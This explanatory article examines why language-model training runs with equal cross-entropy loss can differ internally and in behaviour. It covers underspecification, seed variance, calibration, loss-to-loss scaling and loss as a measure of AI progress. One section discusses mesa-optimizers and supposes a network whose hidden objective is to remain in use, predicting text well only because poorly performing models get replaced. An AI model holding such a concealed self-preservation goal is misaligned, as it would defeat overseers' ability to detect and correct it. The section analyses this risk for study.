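# Why runs with the same cross-entropy loss can learn different internal solutions

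## What the loss measures and what it means for two runs to differ

Cross-entropy loss is the standard measure of how well a language model predicts text. A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Training adjusts the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, so that the tokens that actually come next get higher probabilities. A run is one complete training of one model. Two runs can finish with nearly the same loss and still produce models that behave differently when someone misspells a question, asks about a rare subject or tries to extract a phone number from the training data.

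### The loss on one sentence

Take the sentence "The dog chased its tail" and suppose that each word is one token. The model receives "The" and predicts the rest one token at a time. Its loss on each prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, 0.5 gives 0.69 and 0.01 gives 4.61. These losses are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The probabilities below come from two invented runs.

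| Token | Run A, probability | Run A, loss | Run B, probability | Run B, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.04 | 3.22 |
| chased | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| its | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| tail | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Mean | | 1.96 | | 1.96 |

The cross-entropy loss is the mean in the bottom row. Perplexity is the exponential of that mean, here about 7.07, so each run was roughly as uncertain as if seven tokens were equally likely at every step. Because perplexity always increases with loss, the two rank models identically, as long as the models read the same text through the same tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens). Splitting "chased" into two tokens changes the number of tokens in the average, which can change the loss even if the model predicts the whole sentence equally well. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure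 of Intelligence* (2026) lists this among the obvious obstacles to comparing figures from different companies.

### Why developers steer by one number

Training needs a single quantity that changes smoothly with the weights, so that an algorithm can work out which way to adjust each one. Cross-entropy is such a quantity, and it needs no human labels because the correct prediction at each position is the next token in the text. Developers also compute the loss on text held out of training, since a model can lower its loss on the training text by memorizing it.

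Developers also commonly use held-out loss to monitor training and compare models, because it generally correlates strongly with performance on tasks, which is much harder to measure fully (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022, *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*). In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a shared measure of progress between developers in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He also published OpenAI's own record, which covers 13 models on one fixed held-out dataset from the company's codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to that record and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since.

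The loss measures how well a model predicts, not how well it performs tasks. Raschka (2026) makes this distinction in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, but still finds it fascinating how well the loss tracks perceived performance. The loss is therefore a good measure, and the question is what two models with the same loss can have in common.

### Four ways for two runs to differ

Two runs can have different weights and compute exactly the same function. Language models today are mostly transformers, whose layers contain blocks of hidden units that each take a weighted sum of their inputs and pass on a result. If two units swap places and keep their incoming and outgoing weights, the block's output stays the same, because the units' contributions can be added in any order. A block of ten units has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*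 (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) describes other changes that leave the function the same. Attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, can also swap places. Even the coordinate system in which layers pass results to one another can be rotated, if the neighbouring weights are rotated to compensate. A network's internal solution is the computation it uses to produce its predictions, and these rearrangements don't change it. A large distance between two sets of weights is therefore poor evidence that the runs learned different things.

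Two models can also make the same predictions through different computations. A calculator and a printed multiplication table both give 56 for 7 × 8, and their answers match for every product in the table. Liu and colleagues considered an extreme case in language modelling, a look-up table whose internal representation of a text is the list of correct probabilities for a missing word. (Their models filled in blanked-out words instead of predicting the next one, but the loss has the same form.) This table has the lowest possible loss, but when Liu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on internal representations, the classifiers did better with those of ordinary trained networks than with the table's.

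How much two models with the same predictions can differ internally depends on whether those predictions match exactly or only nearly. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies the last step of a network, where the model compares its internal vector for the text with a vector for each token and turns the matches into probabilities. If two models whose vectors have the same number of dimensions give exactly the same probabilities for every input, then, under a mild condition on how varied the vectors are, their internal vectors differ only by an invertible linear map, which is a change of coordinates. This result does not cover the earlier layers.

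The constraint disappears when predictions are only nearly equal. Nielsen and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between two models (the extra loss from predicting with one distribution when the other is true) can be arbitrarily small while their internal vectors remain far from any linear match. Their construction starts from one model and rearranges which token vectors are neighbours. It then moves the text vectors so that each keeps its angle to the vector of its most probable token. Lengthening all the token vectors makes both models put more probability on the top token they agree on, so the differences between their other probabilities shrink towards zero. The text vectors stay arranged in two different patterns. This requires extremely confident models, and ordinary text is often unpredictable, so the result is best read as a proof that such a mismatch is possible. Nielsen and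 colleagues did observe a similar mechanism in real classifiers of small images.

Runs A and B in the table differ more visibly, because they disagree about ordinary text. B gave "dog" twice the probability that A did and "tail" half, so its loss was 0.69 nats lower on "dog" and 0.69 nats higher on "tail", and the differences cancel. Image classifiers show a similar pattern on a large scale. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network. The copies differed only in the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as its initial weights and the order of its data. On the test images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. But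 on average, two copies gave different answers for 16% of the images.

The remaining possibility is that two runs behave alike on ordinary inputs but differently on unusual ones. D'Amour and colleagues tested the same 50 networks on heavily pixelated versions of the photographs. Average accuracy fell to 19.7%, and the standard deviation between runs rose to 2.4 percentage points, more than twenty times its value on the clean images. A run's score on clean images was a poor predictor of its score on pixelated ones. Researchers call data from the same source as the training data in-distribution, and data from a different source out-of-distribution. An in-distribution test would have shown almost no difference between the 50 networks.

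### What the differences look like to a user

Robustness is the ability to keep working when the input changes in a way that should not matter. Two models might answer a question about train times equally well, but only one might still answer it when the question is full of typing errors.

A shortcut is a rule that works on the training distribution but fails when an accidental regularity disappears. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin cancer classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn the ink around lesions they already judged to be cancerous, so ink predicted cancer in the training photographs, but there is no ink on a patient whom no doctor has examined yet.

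Memorisation means that a model has stored particular training examples and can reproduce or recognise them. One run might complete a private phone number from its training data, while another gives a plausible but wrong number. The held-out text does not contain the number, so both runs can still have the same held-out loss.

Capability damage occurs when a model loses a specific ability but its average loss barely changes. For example, an engineer might compress a model to fit on a phone and find that it can no longer do long division. If one token in 10,000 depends on that skill and the loss on each such token rises by 3 nats, the average loss rises by only 0.0003 nats.

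### Seeds and underspecification

Chance often determines which of several equally good models a run arrives at. D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many different predictors with similar held-out performance. This is a problem when those predictors behave differently on other data, because nothing in the pipeline favours the ones that behave well.

Their simplest example is a textbook model of an epidemic, with no neural network. It has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D for which a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so the early data determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.8 with D = 2 and β = 0.35 with D = 20 both give growth of 0.3 a day and fit the early case counts equally well. But in the model, the first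 epidemic peaks with about 8% of the population infected at once, and the second with about 58%. More data from the same early weeks would barely help to choose between them, but data from later in the epidemic would help, as would outside knowledge about how long patients stay infectious.

Not every shortcut comes from underspecification. The ink on the skin photographs may have carried information that the image itself lacked, because the doctors had examined the patients. If so, the best possible predictor for that dataset would have had to use the ink, and a run that ignored it would have had a higher loss. Retraining with a new seed would not fix this. In an underspecified problem, a model without the shortcut can score just as well, and some seeds may find it. The two cases need different remedies, and repeated runs help to tell them apart. A fault that appears in every run suggests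 a problem with the data or the method, while underspecification is the likelier cause if the fault varies with the seed. D'Amour and colleagues also found such variation in BERT, an early language model from Google, whose reliance on gender stereotypes differed between runs.

Runs with different seeds can still share an odd behaviour, though its strength varies. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines nine runs of a small language model with 160 million parameters. Three vary the overall seed, three only the order of the data, and three only the initial weights. At one stage of training, all nine do worse than chance on a test built around sentences in which a name occurs twice, with accuracy at the low point ranging from 14.7% to 36.3%. In all nine, the preference for the wrong answer weakens when the experimenters replace the second occurrence with a different name.

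### What was held equal

Studies of "equivalent" models match them on different properties, and only some match the loss. Liu and colleagues match it about as strictly as possible. They generated artificial text from known rules, which let them calculate the lowest loss any model could reach (3.196 nats for one dataset, all of it due to the unpredictability of the text itself), and trained models until they came very close to that minimum. Near the minimum, models have almost the same predictions as well as almost the same loss, so any remaining difference between them is hard to explain by one being the better predictor. However, the text is artificial, and they thought reaching the minimum on real text at scale would take too much compute.

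*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) matches models more loosely. Within each of five groups, the models share a design, a size and a ratio of training tokens to parameters, and differ only in weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero during training. The paper compares their losses only afterwards. In three of the groups, some models with similar held-out loss reached different accuracy on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning, a further round of training on a narrower task. Lower loss still tended to go with better results, but in some cases the model with the lower loss did worse.

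The ResNet experiment matched networks on accuracy, which counts only whether the top answer is right. A classifier that gives the right label a probability of 0.51 and one that gives it 0.99 are equally accurate on that image, but their losses are 0.67 and 0.01. The 50 networks are therefore strong evidence of underspecification but only indirect evidence about equal loss. *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms* (2026) has the same limitation. It studies models given extra training on deliberately altered text to help them handle dialects. Several kinds of alteration led to comparable task scores. With one of them, the gains correlated strongly with how much more alike the model's representations of standard and dialect sentences became (0.81), and hardly at all with better prediction of text (0.01). This is good evidence that models can reach similar scores in different ways, but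 the models could still have differed in loss.

Two runs trained on the same amount of data can be even less alike than two runs with the same loss. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), two variants of a run differed by more than 2 nats in held-out loss after the same 268 million tokens, but finished with similar losses. Runs with the same training loss can also differ, since one may have reached that loss by learning general patterns and the other partly by memorizing its examples.

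Models with the same pretraining loss can also differ because of later training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, with roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. Pretraining loss does not depend on that stage, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The gap between the scores therefore shows how much later training can add, but it is not evidence that two pretraining runs with the same loss learned different things.

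The meaning of any such comparison therefore depends on what the researchers held equal. If they matched the loss, it also matters which text they measured it on, and whether they measured it before or after the training that made the models differ.

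## What an equal average allows and rules out

### Entropy and excess loss

Part of any model's loss comes from unpredictability in the text. After "The coin came up", the next word is "heads" half the time and "tails" half the time, and no model can predict which. The best possible model gives each word a probability of 0.5 and has an average loss of 0.69 nats. Suppose another model gives "heads" 0.7 and "tails" 0.3. Its loss is 0.36 nats when the next word is "heads" and 1.20 when it is "tails", or 0.78 on average. The extra 0.09 nats come from its incorrect probabilities.

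The same split works for any text. Let p(x) be the true probability that token x comes next in some context, and q(x) the model's probability. The model's average loss in that context is −Σ p(x) ln q(x). Adding and subtracting Σ p(x) ln p(x) gives

−Σ p(x) ln q(x) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x) + Σ p(x) ln [p(x)/q(x)]

The sum that contains only p is the entropy, which measures how unpredictable the next token is. The sum that contains the ratio is the KL divergence of the model from the truth. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities are exactly right. Averaging over all contexts gives

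loss = entropy of the text + average KL divergence

If we treat text as random draws from a fixed source, which is an idealisation, the average KL divergence is the model's excess loss, e. The entropy is the same for two models tested on the same text, so equal losses mean equal excess losses. The models' errors can still differ. If a coin is fair, a model that gives "heads" 0.7 and a model that gives it 0.3 both have an excess loss of 0.09 nats, but one overestimates the chance of heads and the other underestimates it.

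Nobody knows the entropy of real text, so nobody knows how large e is. Researchers can estimate the entropy by training models of many sizes on different amounts of data, fitting a formula to the losses, and calculating the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) fitted two such formulas to the same runs and got remaining losses of 1.42 and 1.03 nats. The second formula better predicted the losses of a larger model, but both figures are estimates. A model with a loss of 2.5 nats on that text would have an excess of 1.08 nats by the first formula and 1.47 by the second.

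### How much a small slice can hide

A slice is a subset of the evaluation tokens, such as all the text in one language. If a slice holds a share a of the tokens, then

e = a × (excess on the slice) + (1 − a) × (excess on the rest)

If a model's average excess loss is e and a slice makes up a fraction a of the text, the excess on the slice is at most e/a, because the excess on the rest cannot be negative. A model with an average excess of 0.02 nats could be 2 nats worse than necessary on 1% of the text, or 20 nats worse on 0.1%. If e is closer to 1 nat, the limit for a 1% slice is about 100 nats, which is too high to constrain the model in practice.

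The bound holds for slices chosen by context, but it can fail for slices chosen by the answer, such as all the positions where the next word is rare. If a rare word has a true probability of 0.1% and the model gives it 0.01%, the average excess loss is 0.0014 nats. Dividing by the word's 0.001 share of positions gives a bound of 1.4 nats, but the model's loss is 2.3 nats too high whenever the word comes up. The average excess is low enough to produce the smaller figure because the model gives the other words slightly too much probability, which reduces its loss the other 99.9% of the time.

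Two models with equal average losses can differ on a slice of tokens if an opposite difference on the remaining tokens offsets it. Suppose run A is 2 nats worse than run B on 0.1% of tokens. That adds 0.002 nats to A's average, which an improvement of 0.002 nats on the other 99.9% offsets. In terms of probabilities, A might give the correct token 0.10 where B gives it 0.74 on the slice, and 0.501 where B gives it 0.500 on the rest.

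Even if nothing offset it, a difference of 0.002 nats would be hard to notice in a small model. Ajroldi and colleagues trained a 50-million-parameter model with five different seeds, and the final held-out losses had a standard deviation of 0.0027 nats. Almost all of that came from the seed, since the limited size of the test set accounted for only about 0.0006. The spread was larger in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), which trained a 300-million-parameter model on only 200 million tokens. Five runs had a standard deviation of 0.0082 nats, and varying only the initial weights or only the data order gave nearly as much. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on three separate samples of a billion tokens. The standard deviation between samples ranged from 0.0002 to 0.0032 nats, depending on the training settings.

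Large runs can be more consistent. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) reports training a model of about 30 billion parameters three times on a trillion tokens, with final held-out losses that differed by at most about 0.04%. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026) gives a figure for the same model design that allows a conversion to nats. A difference of 0.0022 nats corresponded to 0.16%, so the loss was around 1.4 nats, and 0.04% of that is about 0.0006 nats. A developer who could afford to repeat such runs might well notice an unexplained difference of 0.002 nats. However, an apparently harmless change can have an effect of that size, since the 0.0022 nats was the average gap over the course of training between two runs that divided the work among processors differently. Greater precision won't help if run A does make up its losses elsewhere, because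 the averages are then equal.

Runs with similar averages can also disagree on many individual answers. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes and found that training was largely stable, with two outliers among the fifty runs. Yet on multiple-choice questions, agreement between seeds settled at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement may come from guessing, since the largest models had only 410 million parameters.

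Runs with the same average loss can easily differ on rarely mentioned facts, because these contribute few tokens to the average. Suppose a text contains nine equally large groups of facts, where each fact in the first group appears once, each in the second twice, each in the third four times, and so on up to 256 times. The most frequent group supplies half of all the tokens that state the facts, and the least frequent supplies 0.2%. Lu and Zhang (2026) used this design in *What the Loss Curve Misses* and found that networks trained with 4-bit arithmetic needed about 1.25 times as many exposures to learn a fact as 16-bit networks with the same held-out loss.

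### What a low loss guarantees

The loss does put a limit on how wrong a model can be on average. A natural way to measure the error in one context is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of tokens. It runs from 0 to 1, and for the model that gave "heads" 0.7 it is 0.2. Pinsker's inequality states that the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. Averaged over contexts, this becomes

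average total variation distance from the truth ≤ √(e/2)

The average can go inside the square root because the square root is concave, so the average of square roots is never more than the square root of the average. For the coin, the bound is 0.21, just above the actual distance. The bound also limits how far apart two models can be. If both have an excess loss of e, each is within √(e/2) of the truth on average, so the average distance between them is at most twice that. The two models that lean opposite ways on the coin are 0.40 apart, and the bound is 0.42.

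This guarantee is strong when e is small. If two models each have an excess of 0.02 nats, they can be at most 0.2 apart on average. This bound explains why the models that Liu and colleagues trained almost to the minimum on artificial text had to make nearly the same predictions. The guarantee is much weaker on real text. With the two estimates of e above, 1.08 and 1.47 nats, the bound on the distance from the truth is 0.73 or 0.86, out of a maximum of 1. The actual distance may be far smaller, but we can't conclude that from a loss of 2.5 nats.

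None of this applies to contexts that never occur in the text, because the loss weights each context by how often it occurs. In practice, the loss also barely constrains predictions in very rare contexts. The held-out set that Ajroldi and colleagues used had 838 million tokens, so it would almost certainly not include a kind of question that turns up once in a trillion tokens.

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, use this freedom to define how underspecified a problem is. Among all the models that a given network design could represent, they look for the largest set whose members all do well on the training and validation data but give different answers on out-of-distribution data. The degree of underspecification is the share of all the models, measured by volume, that this set takes up. In one of their examples, photographs show cars in cities and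 birds in nature. A classifier can label almost all of them correctly from either the object or the background, and the difference matters only for photographs that break the pattern, such as one of a bird in a street. They conclude that good validation results alone cannot identify the model that will do best on out-of-distribution data.

### Confidence and accuracy

Unlike accuracy, the loss depends on how sure a model is, and it punishes confident mistakes heavily. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, analyse a model that chooses between two answers and always gives its choice the same probability, c. If the model is right a fraction A of the time, then

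loss = −A ln c − (1 − A) ln(1 − c)

| Accuracy A | Confidence c | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.993 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 0.90 | 0.999 | 0.69 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The model that is right 80% of the time has the same loss as one that is right 90% of the time but gives every answer 99.3% confidence. If that confidence rises to 99.9%, the more accurate model's loss is about the same as a coin toss's. For a given accuracy, loss is lowest when confidence equals accuracy, so if two models of this kind have equal loss but different accuracy, at least one is badly calibrated. That difference can be shallow, since lowering the second model's confidence from 0.993 to 0.90 would cut its loss by a third without changing any of its answers. The formula describes a simplified case, because a real model's confidence varies from answer to answer.

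Veličković and colleagues trained a small transformer to say whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. They saved a copy every 100 training steps and tested each one. On strings of the lengths used in training, up to 16 bits, copies with lower loss were nearly always more accurate (the correlation between loss and accuracy was −0.94). On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, so copies with higher loss tended to be more accurate. The most accurate copy on these longer strings had one of the highest losses and was one of the most confident.

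### Long copies with one mistake

Veličković and colleagues also prove that a model copying strings of bits can get a long string wrong with almost no effect on its loss. They assume a decoder-only transformer, in which each position can use only the tokens before it, and the model always outputs the most probable bit. They also assume that its position embeddings, the vectors that encode each token's position, come from a compact set, as in most current models.

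Suppose the model can copy every prefix of some infinite bit string, giving each correct bit a probability of at least 1 − γ, where γ is less than one half. Then for any ε > 0 and every sufficiently large N, there is another string of N bits that the model copies wrongly with an average loss of at most −ln(1 − γ) + ε. If the model copies the original string with complete certainty, γ is 0, and its average loss on the wrongly copied strings goes to zero as they get longer.

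The proof relies on an earlier result that such transformers are continuous. When the input is long enough, changing a tiny fraction of it barely changes the output probabilities. If one bit is flipped in a long string that the model copies correctly, the probabilities hardly change, so the model still outputs the original string and gets one bit in N wrong. Numerical safeguards keep the loss on any single bit finite, so the mistake adds less to the average as N grows. For example, a loss of 10 nats on one bit adds only 0.001 to the average over 10,000 bits. Training has little chance of correcting the mistake, because the gradient, which determines how the weights are changed, shrinks in the same way.

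They tested the effect on Gemma 3 4B, a Google language model with 4 billion parameters, by asking it to copy either a string of 0s or the same string with a 1 at the end. As the strings got longer, the losses on the two moved closer together, while the probability of copying the final 1 correctly fell sharply. The results were noisy, partly because Gemma counts badly and sometimes predicted the end of the line or of its answer too early, but the trend fits the theorem.

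The theorem assumes a model that copies one string perfectly at every length, which is a strong assumption for a real model. It also compares one model's loss on two inputs, while the question here is about two models, but the averaging works the same way in both cases. If a second model could copy the altered string correctly, its loss on that string would be almost the same as the first model's. The problem is most serious when a single token decides whether a long answer is right.

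### Different goals with the same loss

The freedom that the loss leaves outside the training text is also the basis of an argument about what advanced AI systems might want. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) starts from the fact that training is an optimizer, which searches through possible weights for ones that score well. The network that comes out of training could be an optimizer too, if it searches through possible actions for ones that serve some objective. The paper's name for such a network is a mesa-optimizer, and inner alignment is the problem of making its objective match the one that training optimizes for. The argument that the loss cannot settle what the objective is goes like this:

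1. The loss depends on a network only through the probabilities it gives in the contexts that the text contains.
2. Training may produce a network that is itself an optimizer and has an objective.
3. Two such networks can have different objectives and still give the same probabilities in all of those contexts.
4. Their objectives call for different behaviour in some other context.
5. The two networks therefore have the same loss, and the loss cannot show which of them training has produced.

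For example, one network might have the objective of predicting text accurately. Another with the same average loss might have the objective of remaining in use, and predict text accurately because developers replace models that don't. Testing them on held-out text from the same source would not distinguish them if they behaved identically there too.

By definition, cross-entropy loss depends only on probabilities, although training often adds terms, such as weight decay, that depend directly on the weights. It is much less certain that networks become optimizers at all. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* stresses that a system can be the product of optimization without pursuing any goal, and treats the conditions that would lead to a mesa-optimizer as a question to investigate. The argument also doesn't require two networks to agree exactly in every training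 context, which would be a lot to assume. If they differed by 10 nats on one token in a million and agreed on the rest, their average losses would differ by only 0.00001 nats.

The argument seems sound, but its conclusion is narrow. It doesn't show that either network is likely, and testing the networks on unusual inputs or examining their internal computations might still distinguish them.

The main reply is that training favours some of the networks with the same loss over others. Teney and colleagues use "inductive biases" to mean the properties of a learning algorithm that determine which model it returns. An algorithm that changes the weights in small steps reaches some solutions more easily than others. It may, for instance, favour flat ones, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. If a network that predicts text for some ulterior reason is harder to reach than one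 that simply predicts text, training may never produce it, even if the two have the same loss.

Work on image models suggests that ordinary training can keep returning to similar solutions even when many others would fit the data equally well. Teney and colleagues wanted a set of models that fitted the same data in different ways, but starting from different random weights did not always make the models differ much, so they had to add a penalty that pushed each model to respond to different features of the input. Some of the models trained with the penalty did better on out-of-distribution data than models trained without it. Reaching similar solutions consistently is therefore reassuring only if there is some reason to think those solutions are the right ones.

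## How well loss predicts ability across many models

Comparisons of many models mostly show that those with the same loss have similar abilities, even though an equal average loss would allow wide differences. Once a researcher knows a model's loss and training data, most other facts about the model add little to a prediction of its average test results.

### Loss-to-loss scaling

Suppose a researcher measures one model's loss on web pages and its loss on exam questions, and plots the pair as a point. Points from many models usually lie close to a smooth curve, so the first loss predicts the second. This pattern is called loss-to-loss scaling, and the usual formula for the curve is a shifted power law:

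L_y ≈ K (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

L_x and L_y are the model's losses on the two datasets. E_x and E_y are the lowest losses this kind of model could reach on those datasets with its training data, and K and κ are fitted constants. If E_x is 2, E_y is 1, K is 1.2 and κ is 0.9, a model with a loss of 3.0 on web pages should have a loss of 2.2 on the exam questions. Lowering the web loss to 2.5 should lower the exam loss to about 1.64.

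Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied what shifts this curve. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of models saved during training) and fitted each curve to 200 to 800 of them, from different model sizes, seeds and stages of training. Then they changed one part of the setup and trained new models from scratch. If the new models fell on the old curve, the change had not affected how one loss relates to the other, even if it had made the models better or worse overall.

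Changing the training data moved the curve substantially, except that models trained on a collection called The Pile lay on the same curve whether or not duplicates had been removed. The curve did not visibly change with model size, the length of text the model could read at once (1,024 to 3,076 tokens), a tenfold change in learning rate or a threefold change in weight decay. The tokenizer's effect is less clear. An early version of the paper described it as moderate, but the final version lists the tokenizer among the factors with limited impact. Part of the early effect came from whether the tokenizer marked the beginning and end of each text.

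The most surprising result was that Llama and Mamba had almost the same curve when trained with the same data and tokenizer. Llama is a transformer, which can access each earlier token directly, while Mamba is a state-space model, which carries a running summary of the text forward. Mayilvahanan and colleagues ask whether such different architectures converge to similar solutions when they learn from the same text. The results are compatible with convergence but don't establish it, because both axes show average losses, and different computations can produce the same average.

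These results are good evidence for trusting loss as a predictor of ability when models share their training data, but they also give reason for caution when the training data differ. Two models with equal loss on the same web pages can have clearly different losses on exam questions if one was trained on educational pages and the other on a broader mixture.

The exam loss in this study measures how much probability the model gives to the correct answer, without comparing it with the wrong ones, so the loss can improve when the score does not. If training raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.01 to 0.05 and that of a wrong answer from 0.02 to 0.10, the loss on the correct answer falls by 1.6 nats, but the wrong answer is still twice as probable. Something like this may explain why Mamba never beat chance on two of the benchmarks, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA, although the curve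 described its losses there just as well.

### Repeated and paraphrased text

Developers are running short of good new text, so they may train on the same text several times or have another model paraphrase it. A model that has read one book five times might seem likely to differ from a model that has read five books, even at the same loss. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, worked out how much reused text is worth by fitting this formula for held-out loss:

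L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + ηD′)^β

N is the number of parameters, D the number of fresh tokens and D′ the number of repeated or paraphrased ones. The other letters are fitted constants, except η, which is the value of a reused token as a fraction of a fresh one. It falls as the amount of reuse grows:

η = (R*/r)(1 − e^(−r/R*)), where r = D′/D

However long training continues, the reused text can never be worth more than R* times the original. For a model with 600 million parameters and 12 billion fresh tokens, the fitted constants put R* for repetition at about 4, so four extra passes over the text are worth about as much as new text 2.5 times its length. R* for paraphrasing is only about 0.7 for the same model and data. Paraphrasing did better for very small models.

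The experiments covered models with 14 million to 600 million parameters, trained on up to 30 billion fresh tokens and 120 billion reused ones. When Qin and colleagues plotted the data-dependent part of the loss against fresh tokens alone, the runs with reused text fell below the curve for ordinary single-pass runs. When they plotted it against D + ηD′ instead, all three kinds of run lay along one curve.

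Some of this agreement is built in, because η was chosen to produce it. But each strategy had only three constants of its own to fit every combination of model size and data, so the fit is still informative. Typical errors were about 2% to 4% of the loss, or roughly 0.1 nats for a model with a loss of 3 nats. That is much larger than the difference between runs with different seeds, which is usually only a few thousandths of a nat.

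The curve relates loss to the amount of data, so it is not evidence about ability. However, the improvements in held-out loss carried over to benchmark results across training settings. This suggests that lowering loss by training repeatedly on the same text also improves ability, although neither held-out loss nor benchmark results can be used to tell how much of the text the model memorised.

### Giving every model the same preparation

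A model with higher loss sometimes gets better benchmark scores, which makes loss seem like a poor predictor of ability. One possible reason is that the models had different preparation for the test. If two models know the same amount of chemistry but only one has seen thousands of multiple-choice questions, that one will probably score higher on a multiple-choice chemistry test.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) tried to remove this advantage in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They gave 61 models the same fine-tuning for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them, and compared the resulting rankings with those from ordinary testing. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 when the rankings agree on half of the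 pairs.

Mean agreement between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks on average ranked 24% of model pairs in opposite orders before the fine-tuning and 12% after it, or about 440 and 220 of the 1,830 pairs among 61 models. Perplexity also predicted benchmark scores much better after the fine-tuning, and even perplexity measured beforehand predicted the later scores.

Many apparent failures of perplexity to predict ability may therefore come from unfair comparisons between models. If a little identical fine-tuning removes a gap in scores, the lower-scoring model probably had most of the necessary ability already. This supports using loss to measure what a model could learn to do, but the gap still matters to someone who has to use the model as it is. Fine-tuning might also remove the differences in robustness or reliance on shortcuts that distinguish two runs.

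The agreement after fine-tuning is also an average over models of very different quality. The weight-decay experiments described earlier show that it can fail among models of the same size with similar losses.

### Loss as a yardstick for AI progress

In late 2026 the leading AI companies began to debate whether loss is good enough to base safety commitments on. Pachocki argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a predictor on a very large body of text. A predictor is also a compressor, because a token takes fewer bits to store when the model gives it a higher probability, about three bits at 1/8 and about one at 1/2. The same text therefore takes less space to store with a lower-loss model.

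overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the figures from OpenAI. On the company's main test set, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. A difference of less than a quarter of a nat thus separates an early chatbot from a system that does original mathematics.

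It is harder to predict which abilities will appear at which loss. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who objected that nobody had predicted where particular capabilities would fall on OpenAI's scale. Loss could rank models correctly and still be a poor guide to what the next one will be able to do.

In the same record, OpenAI's models improved over almost three years with little change in loss. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, at either end of that period, had similar losses, and Don't Worry About the Vase attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them to later training and the shift to reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was the exception.

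Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, who work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did before. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. But neither METR's own index nor the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, showed a matching acceleration.

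Three METR researchers offered a possible explanation in a follow-up note. Loss scores each prediction separately, while these indexes let a model write many tokens before answering. Models differ in how well they use those tokens. If OpenAI's earlier progress came mostly from using them better, and its 2026 progress mostly from better prediction, ability could have risen steadily while the loss stayed nearly flat and then dropped. This hypothesis fits OpenAI's statement that step-by-step reasoning doesn't reduce a model's perplexity.

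The acceleration may partly reflect OpenAI catching up after delays. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that a model from around March 2026 combined two years of delayed research. OpenAI could then have used spare computing power for several larger runs in quick succession. If so, extending the steep fall into the future would be a mistake. The measurements are also somewhat uncertain, because the test set is small and may favour recent models that trained on more code.

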